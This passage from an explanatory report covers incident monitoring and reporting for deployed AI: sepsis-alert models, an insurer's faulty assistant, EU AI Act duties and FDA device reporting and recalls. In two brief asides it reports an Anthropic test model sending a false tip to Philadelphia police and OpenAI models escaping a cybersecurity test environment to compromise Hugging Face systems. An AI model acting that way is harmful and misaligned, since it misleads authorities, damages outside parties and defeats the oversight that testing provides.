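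Hospitals could also choose who saw the alerts. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, first ran the model in the background to test it, according to a presentation from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021). It then ran a randomised study in its emergency department, sending the alerts to pharmacists as well as the treating team. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). This is the best evidence that an outside correction helped patients, but the study covered only one centre and can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the pharmacist.

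Finally, hospitals could switch the alerts off. The University of Michigan did so in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose from 953 to 1,363 in the first weeks of COVID-19, although the number of patients had fallen by 35%. They did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct.

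#### The vendor's second version

Only Epic could repair the model itself. It began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). Hospitals could now have the model fine-tuned on their own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better at every site. When both versions caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The threshold for catching 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's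 setting could get very different results. The study was not designed to show whether the new version saves lives.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, which greatly reduced their number. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local fine-tuning at three hospitals near Boston, where it raised 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours, however, lowered its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because an early false alarm silenced the alerts nearer the onset of sepsis. Muting saves staff from interruptions, but before adopting it, a hospital should count the cases that muting hides.

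A vendor's repair also helps only customers who install it. In August 2025, three years after the release, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

### When a change makes the deployer a provider

Adjusting a vendor's product can have legal consequences. For radiology tools, Awais and Rehman distinguish local testing, which hospitals should do anyway, from retraining, which will almost always require the vendor's involvement and a regulatory review. Changing a threshold falls in between and depends on what the product's specifications allow.

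The EU AI Act draws its own line in Article 25. The Act puts most duties for "high-risk" systems on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it:

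- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use;
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or if it changes the purpose the provider assessed. Editing a prompt or threshold within limits the provider has already assessed should not count as substantial, but retraining the model or removing a required human approval might.

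Using a system for a new purpose is the easier way to become a provider by accident. If a personnel department starts ranking job applicants with a general office assistant, it may become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code. The insurer built its own assistant, so it is probably already the provider of that system, though the system is not high-risk. Using the assistant to set individual prices for health insurance would make it high-risk. Switching off a function would rarely create a new purpose.

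When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must normally supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a deployer should check for such a statement before putting the system to a new use. The deployer should also ask which settings the original provider's assessment covered, because there may be no time to find out during an incident.

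## Reporting incidents to vendors, authorities and the people affected

Suppose a fault in the vendor's model produces a dangerous answer once in every million conversations. The insurer, with 100,000 conversations a month, would see such an answer about once every ten months, and would have only a one in three chance of seeing at least two in a year. Its staff could reasonably attribute a single case to bad luck. A thousand deployers of the same size would together handle 100 million conversations a month and see about 100 dangerous answers.

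The vendor will hear of only a few of these cases. The insurer's weighted review finds about a quarter of its serious errors. If each deployer finds the same share and reports one in ten of those, the vendor gets two or three reports a month, which is still far more than any one customer could collect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses for incident reports, which can reveal new kinds of risk, show whether safety measures work and help insurers price AI risks.

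### What to send to the vendor

For the leak fault, a report that the vendor's engineers can use would contain:

- the identifiers and times of the failed requests, with the time zone, and of a few similar requests that went well;
- the model version, platform and settings;
- the shortest conversation that still reproduces the fault, with the system prompt and the documents the model read;
- the answer the assistant gave, the correct answer and the policy clause that makes it correct;
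- the replay counts (20 wrong answers in 50 with nothing changed, 1 in 50 without the short-answer instruction, 1 in 50 on the previous model version);
- the extent of the harm, which was 30 wrong answers in 200 conversations over ten days, and the number of customers known to have spent money as a result;
- what the insurer has already changed, so that nobody at the vendor tests a configuration that no longer exists;
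- the insurer's questions, such as whether other customers have reported the same fault and when the vendor expects to repair it.

The insurer should replace names, addresses and contract numbers with invented ones before it sends the conversation. It then has to replay the edited version, because a small change in the text can make the fault disappear. It should also send a short first report on the day it finds the fault, with the request identifiers and one example, because the vendor may delete its records of the requests before a complete report is ready. It can send the rest when the replays are done.

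When the vendor says it has fixed the fault, the insurer should rerun the 50 replays to check, because the vendor may have fixed a different problem with similar symptoms.

A deployer that runs downloaded weights has even more reason to report faults, because the maker never receives the deployer's traffic and may learn of a fault only if somebody reports it.

### What to tell the people affected

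The 30 customers who received a wrong answer about leaks need to hear from the insurer before they spend money on the strength of it. Telephoning them all takes about four hours at eight minutes each, so there is little excuse for waiting until the cause is known. Each customer should learn:

- which answer was wrong, and on what date the assistant gave it;
- what the policy actually covers;
- what to do now, for example to hold off hiring a builder;
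- what the insurer will do for customers who have already paid for repairs;
- how to reach a person who knows the case, and how to complain.

A message that "some customers may have received inaccurate information" would fail on nearly all of these points, and many readers would assume it was about someone else.

The insurer has to do more about the opposite mistake, where the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a burst pipe is not covered. That customer will probably never claim or complain, so the insurer has to search its logs for affected customers and tell them they are owed money.

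If the insurer cannot tell which customers received the wrong answer, perhaps because it kept too little of the conversations, it should write to all 200 who asked about leaks. The message has to say plainly that the answer they received may have been right. Most of the 200 will worry unnecessarily, which is another harm caused by poor records.

### Reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on both the deployer of a high-risk system and its provider, which is often the application vendor. The rules work in this order:

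1. **Check whether the system is high-risk.** The insurer's home insurance assistant is not. The Act's list includes systems that screen job applicants, score credit, price life or health insurance for individuals, or rank emergency calls.
2. **Check whether the event is a serious incident.** It is one if an incident or malfunction of the system leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
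3. **The deployer gives notice.** Article 26(5), as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets it out, requires the deployer to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices such products).
4. **The provider reports to the authority.** Article 73 sets the deadlines below.
5. **The provider investigates.** It must assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause.

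| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

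These are outer limits. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that a link between the system and the harm exists or is reasonably likely. After a death, it is due as soon as the provider suspects a link. If facts are missing, the provider may send an initial report and complete it later.

Article 26(5) also gives the deployer two duties that apply even without a serious incident. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass on what it learns to the provider. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system.

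#### How the draft guidance reads the rules

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines several terms that the Act leaves open. It interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as a duty to do so within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer should treat it as unreachable, and the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer.

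Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The link can be indirect. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relying on that reading chooses the wrong treatment, the system has contributed to the harm even though the doctor made the final decision.

It treats interference with fundamental rights as reportable only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. In one of its examples, an insurance risk-scoring tool infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises the premiums of those with certain hereditary conditions. Damage to property counts as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

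These reporting rules would not apply to the burst pipe case. A false statement about insurance cover causes a financial loss, which is not on the Act's list. Advice to switch the electricity back on in a flooded kitchen could cause a death, but Article 73 still would not apply because the assistant is not high-risk.

The 24-hour rules are still a proposal. The Act told the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* repeats the Commission's plan to develop the guidance during 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that takes account of the July 2026 amendments.

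#### Which duties apply now

The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are among them.

| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | Provider of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 26, for listed uses such as recruitment or credit scoring | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
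| Article 26, for AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices | Deployer | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 73 | Provider of the high-risk system | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably the two dates above in practice |

Sources disagree about the date in the last row. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the amended text supports that date because Article 73 is not on the list of postponed provisions. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028. The later dates make more sense in practice because Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and until then the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply, so the article seems to cover no providers yet.

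Only the duty for general-purpose models already matters to the insurer, although it falls on the vendor. If the insurer's assistant contributed to a death, the insurer's report could alert the vendor to an incident that the vendor should report to the AI Office.

A provider of a high-risk system will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the same company, or group of companies, made both the model and the system. Exceptions include regulated financial institutions. A deployer should find out in advance which authority supervises each high-risk system it uses.

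#### A worked timeline

A regional ambulance service buys a system that ranks emergency calls. In January 2028, after the duties for such systems have taken effect, the system gives a call about chest pain a low priority. The ambulance comes late and the patient dies. The service finds the error four days later.

| Date and time | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10 January, 02:00 | The system ranks the call too low, and the patient dies | None yet, because nobody has noticed |
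| Friday 14 January, 10:00 | A reviewer compares calls with outcomes and suspects the ranking | The service is now aware |
| Friday, 11:00 | Dispatchers go back to ranking calls themselves | Suspend a system that may be dangerous |
| Friday, 12:00 | The service informs the provider, then the distributor and the authority | "Immediately", or by 10:00 on Saturday under the draft guidance |
| Saturday 15 January, 12:00 | The provider has not answered | The draft guidance treats it as unreachable, and its duties pass to the service |
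| Saturday, 15:00 | The service sends the authority an incomplete report | Report a death as soon as a link is suspected |
| Saturday 22 January | The authority must have taken appropriate measures | Seven days after receiving the report |
| Monday 24 January | Last day on which the report could have arrived | Ten days after becoming aware |

Because the provider has not responded, the ambulance service has to investigate a system whose inner workings it cannot inspect, and it may be badly equipped to do so. A safety contact named in the contract and staffed at weekends would avoid this.

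Article 73 does not make clear whose awareness starts its time limits. They run from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the draft guidance counts from the provider's own awareness. On that reading, if a deployer waited a week to notify the provider, the provider's deadline would also fall a week later. The deployer would have breached its own duty, but the authority would still get the provider's report late.

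### Occurrence, detection and notice

Legal deadlines usually start when somebody becomes aware of an incident, which may be long after it happened. In the Philadelphia case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic test model sent a false tip to the city's police in July. The incident was not detected until late September, so Anthropic could not have told the police before then that the tip was false.

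If a rule like the EU's 15-day limit had applied, a report in early October would have been on time, even though the police could by then have had the false tip on file since July. A reporting law can shorten the time between detection and notice, but the longer delay in this case came before detection, and only better monitoring could have shortened it.

The insurer should therefore record all three times for every incident. For the leak fault, they might be 1 June for the first wrong answer and 11 June for both its discovery and the first calls to customers. An insurer that recorded only the last two would conclude that it had responded the same day and had nothing to improve, even though the fault had gone unnoticed for ten days.

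### Laws that leave ordinary deployers out

American state laws on AI incidents apply to the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. An insurer that only uses such a developer's model has no duty to report under either law.

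Matias and Zhang, who work with the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to this approach in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). New York's law defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them, but the risk of an AI agent depends more on how independently it acts, where an organisation uses it and which tools it can operate. They also argue that reporting should span the whole deployment supply chain, because the developer of a model with downloadable weights can't easily see what happens to it. The insurer's case supports this second argument, because the insurer's own logs and claim files contain most of the evidence about the leak fault and no AI law obliges it to show them to anybody.

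Even AI developers may not be legally required to report some serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that Californian officials found the event below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

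### Duties from finance, security and privacy law

A deployer may have to report incidents under laws that aren't specific to AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms, including insurers, to report major IT incidents to their regulator. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers essential services such as electricity and water. An organisation under NIS2 must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

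Both laws were written with outages and cyberattacks in mind, so they fit some AI failures better than others. If a vendor's model disappeared overnight and an insurer could not process claims for days, the insurer might well have to report a major incident under DORA. Thirty wrong answers about leaks from an assistant that was running normally probably would not qualify, even if they cost customers more. The deployer's incident plan should list which existing laws apply to it and what would trigger each one. For hospitals, the list includes the reporting rules for medical devices.

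Data protection law can also apply. If the assistant shows one customer another customer's contract, the insurer may have to report a personal data breach, whether the model, a tool or a database caused it.

The Act includes a rule meant to limit double reporting. If a provider of a listed high-risk system already has equivalent duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. According to the draft guidance, this covers financial firms that score credit or price life and health insurance. A life insurer would therefore report a breakdown of its pricing system under DORA and discrimination by that system under the AI Act.

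### Public databases and their dependence on the news

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a research project that collects cases of harm involving AI. In July 2026 it contained 1,597 incidents. The project explains its purpose by comparison with aviation, which became safe by studying and archiving its failures. Without a shared record of failures, companies repeat each other's mistakes.

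The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), the monitor searches the world's mainstream media every day for AI incidents and hazards. Software then writes much of the analysis. One entry, labelled as AI-generated, describes students who cheated in exams with smart glasses connected to Gemini and GPT-4o.

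Both collections depend heavily on journalists, so they are more likely to include an airline passenger who wins a case over a chatbot than a householder who quietly pays for a new ceiling. A deployer can use the databases to see what has gone wrong elsewhere and turn some of the cases into test questions, but not to estimate how often a fault occurs, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed and don't count the conversations that went well.

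The two projects also define "incident" differently. The OECD uses the word only for events that caused harm and calls events that could have caused harm "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses among incidents and notes that no agreed definition existed in July 2025. A deployer that submits a case should say explicitly whether anybody was harmed.

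Some channels keep reports confidential. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes one that the non-profit research organisation MITRE opened in April 2025. It is for malicious acts, such as tampering with a model or cloning a voice, so a report of gradual damage from an honest mistake would not belong there.

### How rarely incidents appear in company filings

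Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether companies tell their investors about publicly known AI incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. For each matched incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed with the US securities regulator over the next 12 months.

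| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language concerned both the technology and the type of harm involved in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies disclosed had usually cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Examples include losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business.

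The search itself seems reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the bottom two rows and found no disclosure that the search had missed. When they rechecked the three legal cases, they decided that one did identify the incident, which would raise the count from four to five.

Companies did not necessarily conceal the other 300 incidents. They use filings to tell investors about matters that could affect the value of their shares, and most AI incidents are too small for that. A company may also have told its customers, a regulator or the press. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the figures are weak evidence about banks or hospitals. The study took its incidents from the news, so it cannot measure how many never became public.

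The study does show that a regulator or customer who hopes to follow AI incidents through securities filings will find almost nothing there. It found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, but the seven disclosures in total were probably too few to reveal even a threefold difference.

### Near misses and the fear of candid reports

Most mandatory reporting starts only after someone has been harmed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends extending it to near misses. It also wants developers to report incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to preserve specified data. Cases that are serious enough would be independently investigated, and regulators would check that developers make their repairs and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

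GovAI makes these proposals for developers of the most capable models, but the argument for reporting near misses also applies to deployers. Suppose the fault that occurs 100 times a month across a thousand deployers causes a loss in one case in ten. As before, deployers find 25 of the 100 cases and report one in ten of those they consider reportable. The vendor then receives 2.5 reports a month if near misses count as reportable, and 0.25 if only losses do. If the vendor needs five matching reports to recognise a pattern, it would take two months with near misses included and 20 months without them. The real difference would be smaller, because customers who lose money complain and their cases are easier to find.

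The objection to reporting near misses is the volume of reports. The draft EU guidance focuses on serious incidents because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. A deployer can still report near misses and limit the volume by sending them to the vendor in a monthly batch and reserving immediate reports for the higher grades on its severity scale. Software can group similar cases before anyone at the vendor reads them.

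Legal risk is harder to deal with. If the insurer writes to its vendor that the assistant misled 30 customers because nobody had tested enough questions about leaks, a customer's lawyer may later obtain the letter and read it out in court. A cautious legal department will delete the explanation, which is the part others could learn most from. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act creates a similar problem by giving some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting.

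A safe harbour is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not count against the organisation that made it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one to protect AI developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI recommends pilots, which seems the right scale because nobody yet knows whether such protection would produce more candid reports about AI. Aviation has long experience with confidential reporting, although its reporters are mostly individuals rather than companies.

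Who is disadvantaged by a safe harbour depends on what it protects. If the law protected everything an organisation reported, an insurer could report a fault and so keep the evidence from the customers it had harmed. A narrower rule would protect only the report and its analysis. The conversation logs, policy wording and replay results would remain available to a court, so a customer with a ruined ceiling could still prove what the insurer's assistant had said. Protection could also lapse if the organisation had acted deliberately or left a reported fault unrepaired.

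Until such a law exists, the insurer can reduce the risk by taking care over what it writes in its report to the vendor. The report should state what happened and what the replays showed, and mark any explanation of the cause as provisional. Questions of fault and liability belong in separate advice from the insurer's lawyers, which courts often protect from disclosure. A confidentiality clause in the vendor contract keeps the report from competitors and the press, but it will not normally stop a court from ordering disclosure.

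## How medicine monitors and recalls products that hospitals cannot alter

Much like the insurer, a hospital that uses a vendor's infusion pump or scan-reading program can stop using the product or change how staff use it, but only the maker can redesign it. Since December 1984, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A 1990 law extended mandatory reporting to hospitals.

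### What hospitals and makers must report

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the current duties. They also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and maker | 10 working days after becoming aware |
| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days after becoming aware |
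| Hospital | A summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days after becoming aware |
| Maker | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days after becoming aware |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires hospitals to report a death or serious injury if a device may have been a factor, even through user error. For example, a hospital has to report it if a nurse misreads a confusing display and gives a dose that kills or seriously injures the patient. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

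The hospital has to report only what it knows or can find out through reasonable internal follow-up. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires the manufacturer to investigate every event, evaluate the cause and obtain whatever the hospital's report left out. No such rule applies to the insurer's vendor, so when the insurer sends it the replay results for the leak fault, only their contract can oblige the vendor to investigate.

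Reports can still take weeks to reach the FDA. Suppose a program misses a stroke on a scan, the patient suffers permanent damage, and a doctor realises this on Monday 2 November 2026. The hospital has until 17 November to tell the maker, because weekends and Veterans Day don't count. The maker then has until 17 December to tell the FDA, 45 days after the doctor noticed.

Near misses are a larger gap in reporting. If the software misses a stroke but a radiologist catches it in time, the hospital can report the malfunction voluntarily but does not have to tell anyone. The maker would have to report a malfunction that could kill someone if it happened again, but it may never hear of it.

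### How people use the reports

Device reports go into FDA's public *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A hospital whose pump has stopped without warning can search for the model and read what others reported. The database covers the past ten years, is updated monthly, and returns up to 500 results per search. Anyone who needs more can download the files.

Each report has a written account of what went wrong and standard problem codes, which let analysts count similar failures across makers. The code for incorrect or imprecise results and readings appeared about 157,000 times in reports from late April to late August 2026, according to openFDA, the agency's data service. The same code could be used for an AI program's wrong diagnosis and a faulty glucose strip. The code for a computer software problem appeared 11,850 times, and the code used when no suitable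 code is available appeared 15,295 times.

FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using its reports to calculate how often a device fails or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, the cause of a reported harm may be unverified, and the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each device. The page also quotes a rule that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the reporter caused the event. That rule partly addresses the fear of candid reports among lawyers for the insurer, although claimants can still read the reports.

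Some reports combine many events, which makes them harder to use. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study of such summary reports in *The BMJ*. The FDA announced in 2019 that it was ending a programme that let makers file quarterly spreadsheets, but it kept allowing summary reports through unpublished exemptions. In the study, 38% of these reports listed the device problem as "insufficient information". Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. A vendor that accepts monthly batches of near misses from its customers should therefore require each batch to state how many near misses it contains.

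The FDA is also replacing the database. In March 2026 it launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. In mid-July, however, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using the old database. The reporting duties have not changed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), but the new system has tools for charting data and comparing products. Morgan Lewis, which advises companies, expects more outsiders to misinterpret the data. That seems likely, because the charts will make it easier to compare devices even though nobody has counted how often each one is used.

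### Recalls that leave the product in place

Under US rules, a recall can mean either sending a product back or correcting it, in which case the maker repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. Many device recalls are corrections, because equipment such as a scanner is hard to ship back to the factory and new software can often fix the fault on site. For example, the FDA (2026) listed a correction to ResMed's Astral ventilator in its August newsletter for MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems.

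The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | A ventilator can stop without sounding an alarm |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | A scan viewer sometimes loads slowly and delays a diagnosis |
| III | Harm is unlikely | A label shows the maker's old address |

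A typical recall runs like this:

1. The maker finds a fault and decides on a correction or removal. If the purpose is to reduce a risk to health, it must report the action to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it.
2. It writes to its customers, explaining which models or versions have the fault, what could go wrong and what to do until the repair.
3. The hospital finds every affected device, including the spare in a cupboard, follows the instructions and confirms to the maker that it has done so.
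4. The maker checks that customers received the notice and acted on it.
5. The FDA classifies and publishes the recall, and closes it once the maker has made all reasonable efforts.

Makers start most recalls voluntarily. If a maker fails to act, the FDA can order a recall, as RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* explains. The FDA's classification of the recall may arrive weeks after the maker's letter, so a hospital has to judge the urgency from the letter.

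In the European Union, the maker of a medical device sends its customers a field safety notice describing the corrective action, and national regulators publish these notices on their websites. A notice can concern anything from a labelling error to a faulty algorithm. The same notice may appear on several national sites, so notices are difficult to count. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the sites of 18 European countries for AI devices and found 686 relevant notices, of which 179 remained after they removed duplicates.

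### How pooled reports reveal a side effect

Drug regulators, like device regulators, receive reports of harm but often don't know how many people used the product without harm. They can still compare the kinds of harm reported for different drugs. If liver injury makes up a much larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all other drugs, that drug deserves a closer look.

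The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a regulator has received these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The ratio is (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4. At the other drugs' rate, about five of the new drug's reports would have mentioned liver injury. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. A common screening rule, published by British researchers in 2001, requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of departure from chance) of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 42.

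Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely, because doctors may prescribe it to people whose livers are already damaged, or a news story may have prompted them to report such cases. The ratio can also miss a real danger. If 1,500 more reports described a harmless rash from the new drug, liver injury would fall to 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1%, and the ratio would drop to 1. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists possible risks of this kind, which the agency has not necessarily confirmed.

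An AI vendor could compare versions of a model in this way. If 12% of reports about a new version concern omitted exclusions and only 3% of reports about older versions do, the ratio is again 4. A fault spread across a thousand deployers would produce the 2.5 reports a month estimated earlier, so the vendor would have the minimum of three reports in just over a month. But the method works only if customers describe the fault in the same terms. If one insurer reports "incomplete answer", another "hallucination" and a third "policy error", software that counts labels will treat them as three unrelated problems.

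### What the reports show about AI devices

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined how well MAUDE works for AI. They linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. By their count, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which the four most-reported device types account for only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Either way, most of the devices have few reports or none.

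A system for identifying microbes accounted for 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app accounted for 275. Babic and colleagues caution that these aren't necessarily bad products, since their makers may report more diligently and some of the glucose reports described user error, such as using expired test strips. A product with few reports may also be dangerous. A platform for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

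All 943 reports omitted the location of the event, compared with 90% of reports on devices in general. Location matters especially for AI because a program trained on one hospital's patients may do badly at another. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for devices in general. The event types were also unreliable. Only two reports were classified as deaths, and each either stated that the death was unrelated to the device or gave no indication that the device was involved.

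A more basic problem is that reports describe single events, while some AI faults appear only across many patients. Suppose a program estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may be healthy. The fault is obvious only across all 100 patients, and nobody files a report about a group. MAUDE has no category for drift, or for a program that works worse for one ethnic group than another. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report every three months on changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results.

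#### How often makers recall AI devices

Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), at a median of 458 days after authorisation. The table shows recalls by whether the maker had reported a clinical performance study, which tests a device in a clinical setting. The confidence intervals were calculated from the counts alone, using Wilson's method.

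| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 1.5% to 4.4% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% to 12.1% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 4.3% to 12.0% |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but the difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the modeled chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a study (95% interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). These intervals overlap almost completely. For a device with no study and a European notice about a usage problem, the estimate is 49%, but it is very uncertain, with an interval from 10% to 98%.

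Makers recalled 12.1% of AI devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with the AI. A search found no matching report in MAUDE or notice in Europe for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though it may have missed some. A hospital that relied on these databases would probably have had no warning of many recalls.

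The recall figures count devices, so patients and hospitals can't use them to judge how risky a device is. If one program has 10 reports after a million scans and another has 5 after a thousand, the first has twice as many reports but, if reporting is equally complete, only one five-hundredth of the reported failure rate. Heavy use also gives people more chances to find a fault, so a bad device that few hospitals use may never be recalled. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. Because these are percentages of reports, they don't measure the share of patients harmed.

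AI companies could do better than medicine here, because a hosted vendor counts every request and the insurer counts every conversation. The insurer's report of 30 wrong answers in 200 conversations about leaks is far more informative than 30 reports of wrong answers without the total number of conversations.

### Approving updates in advance

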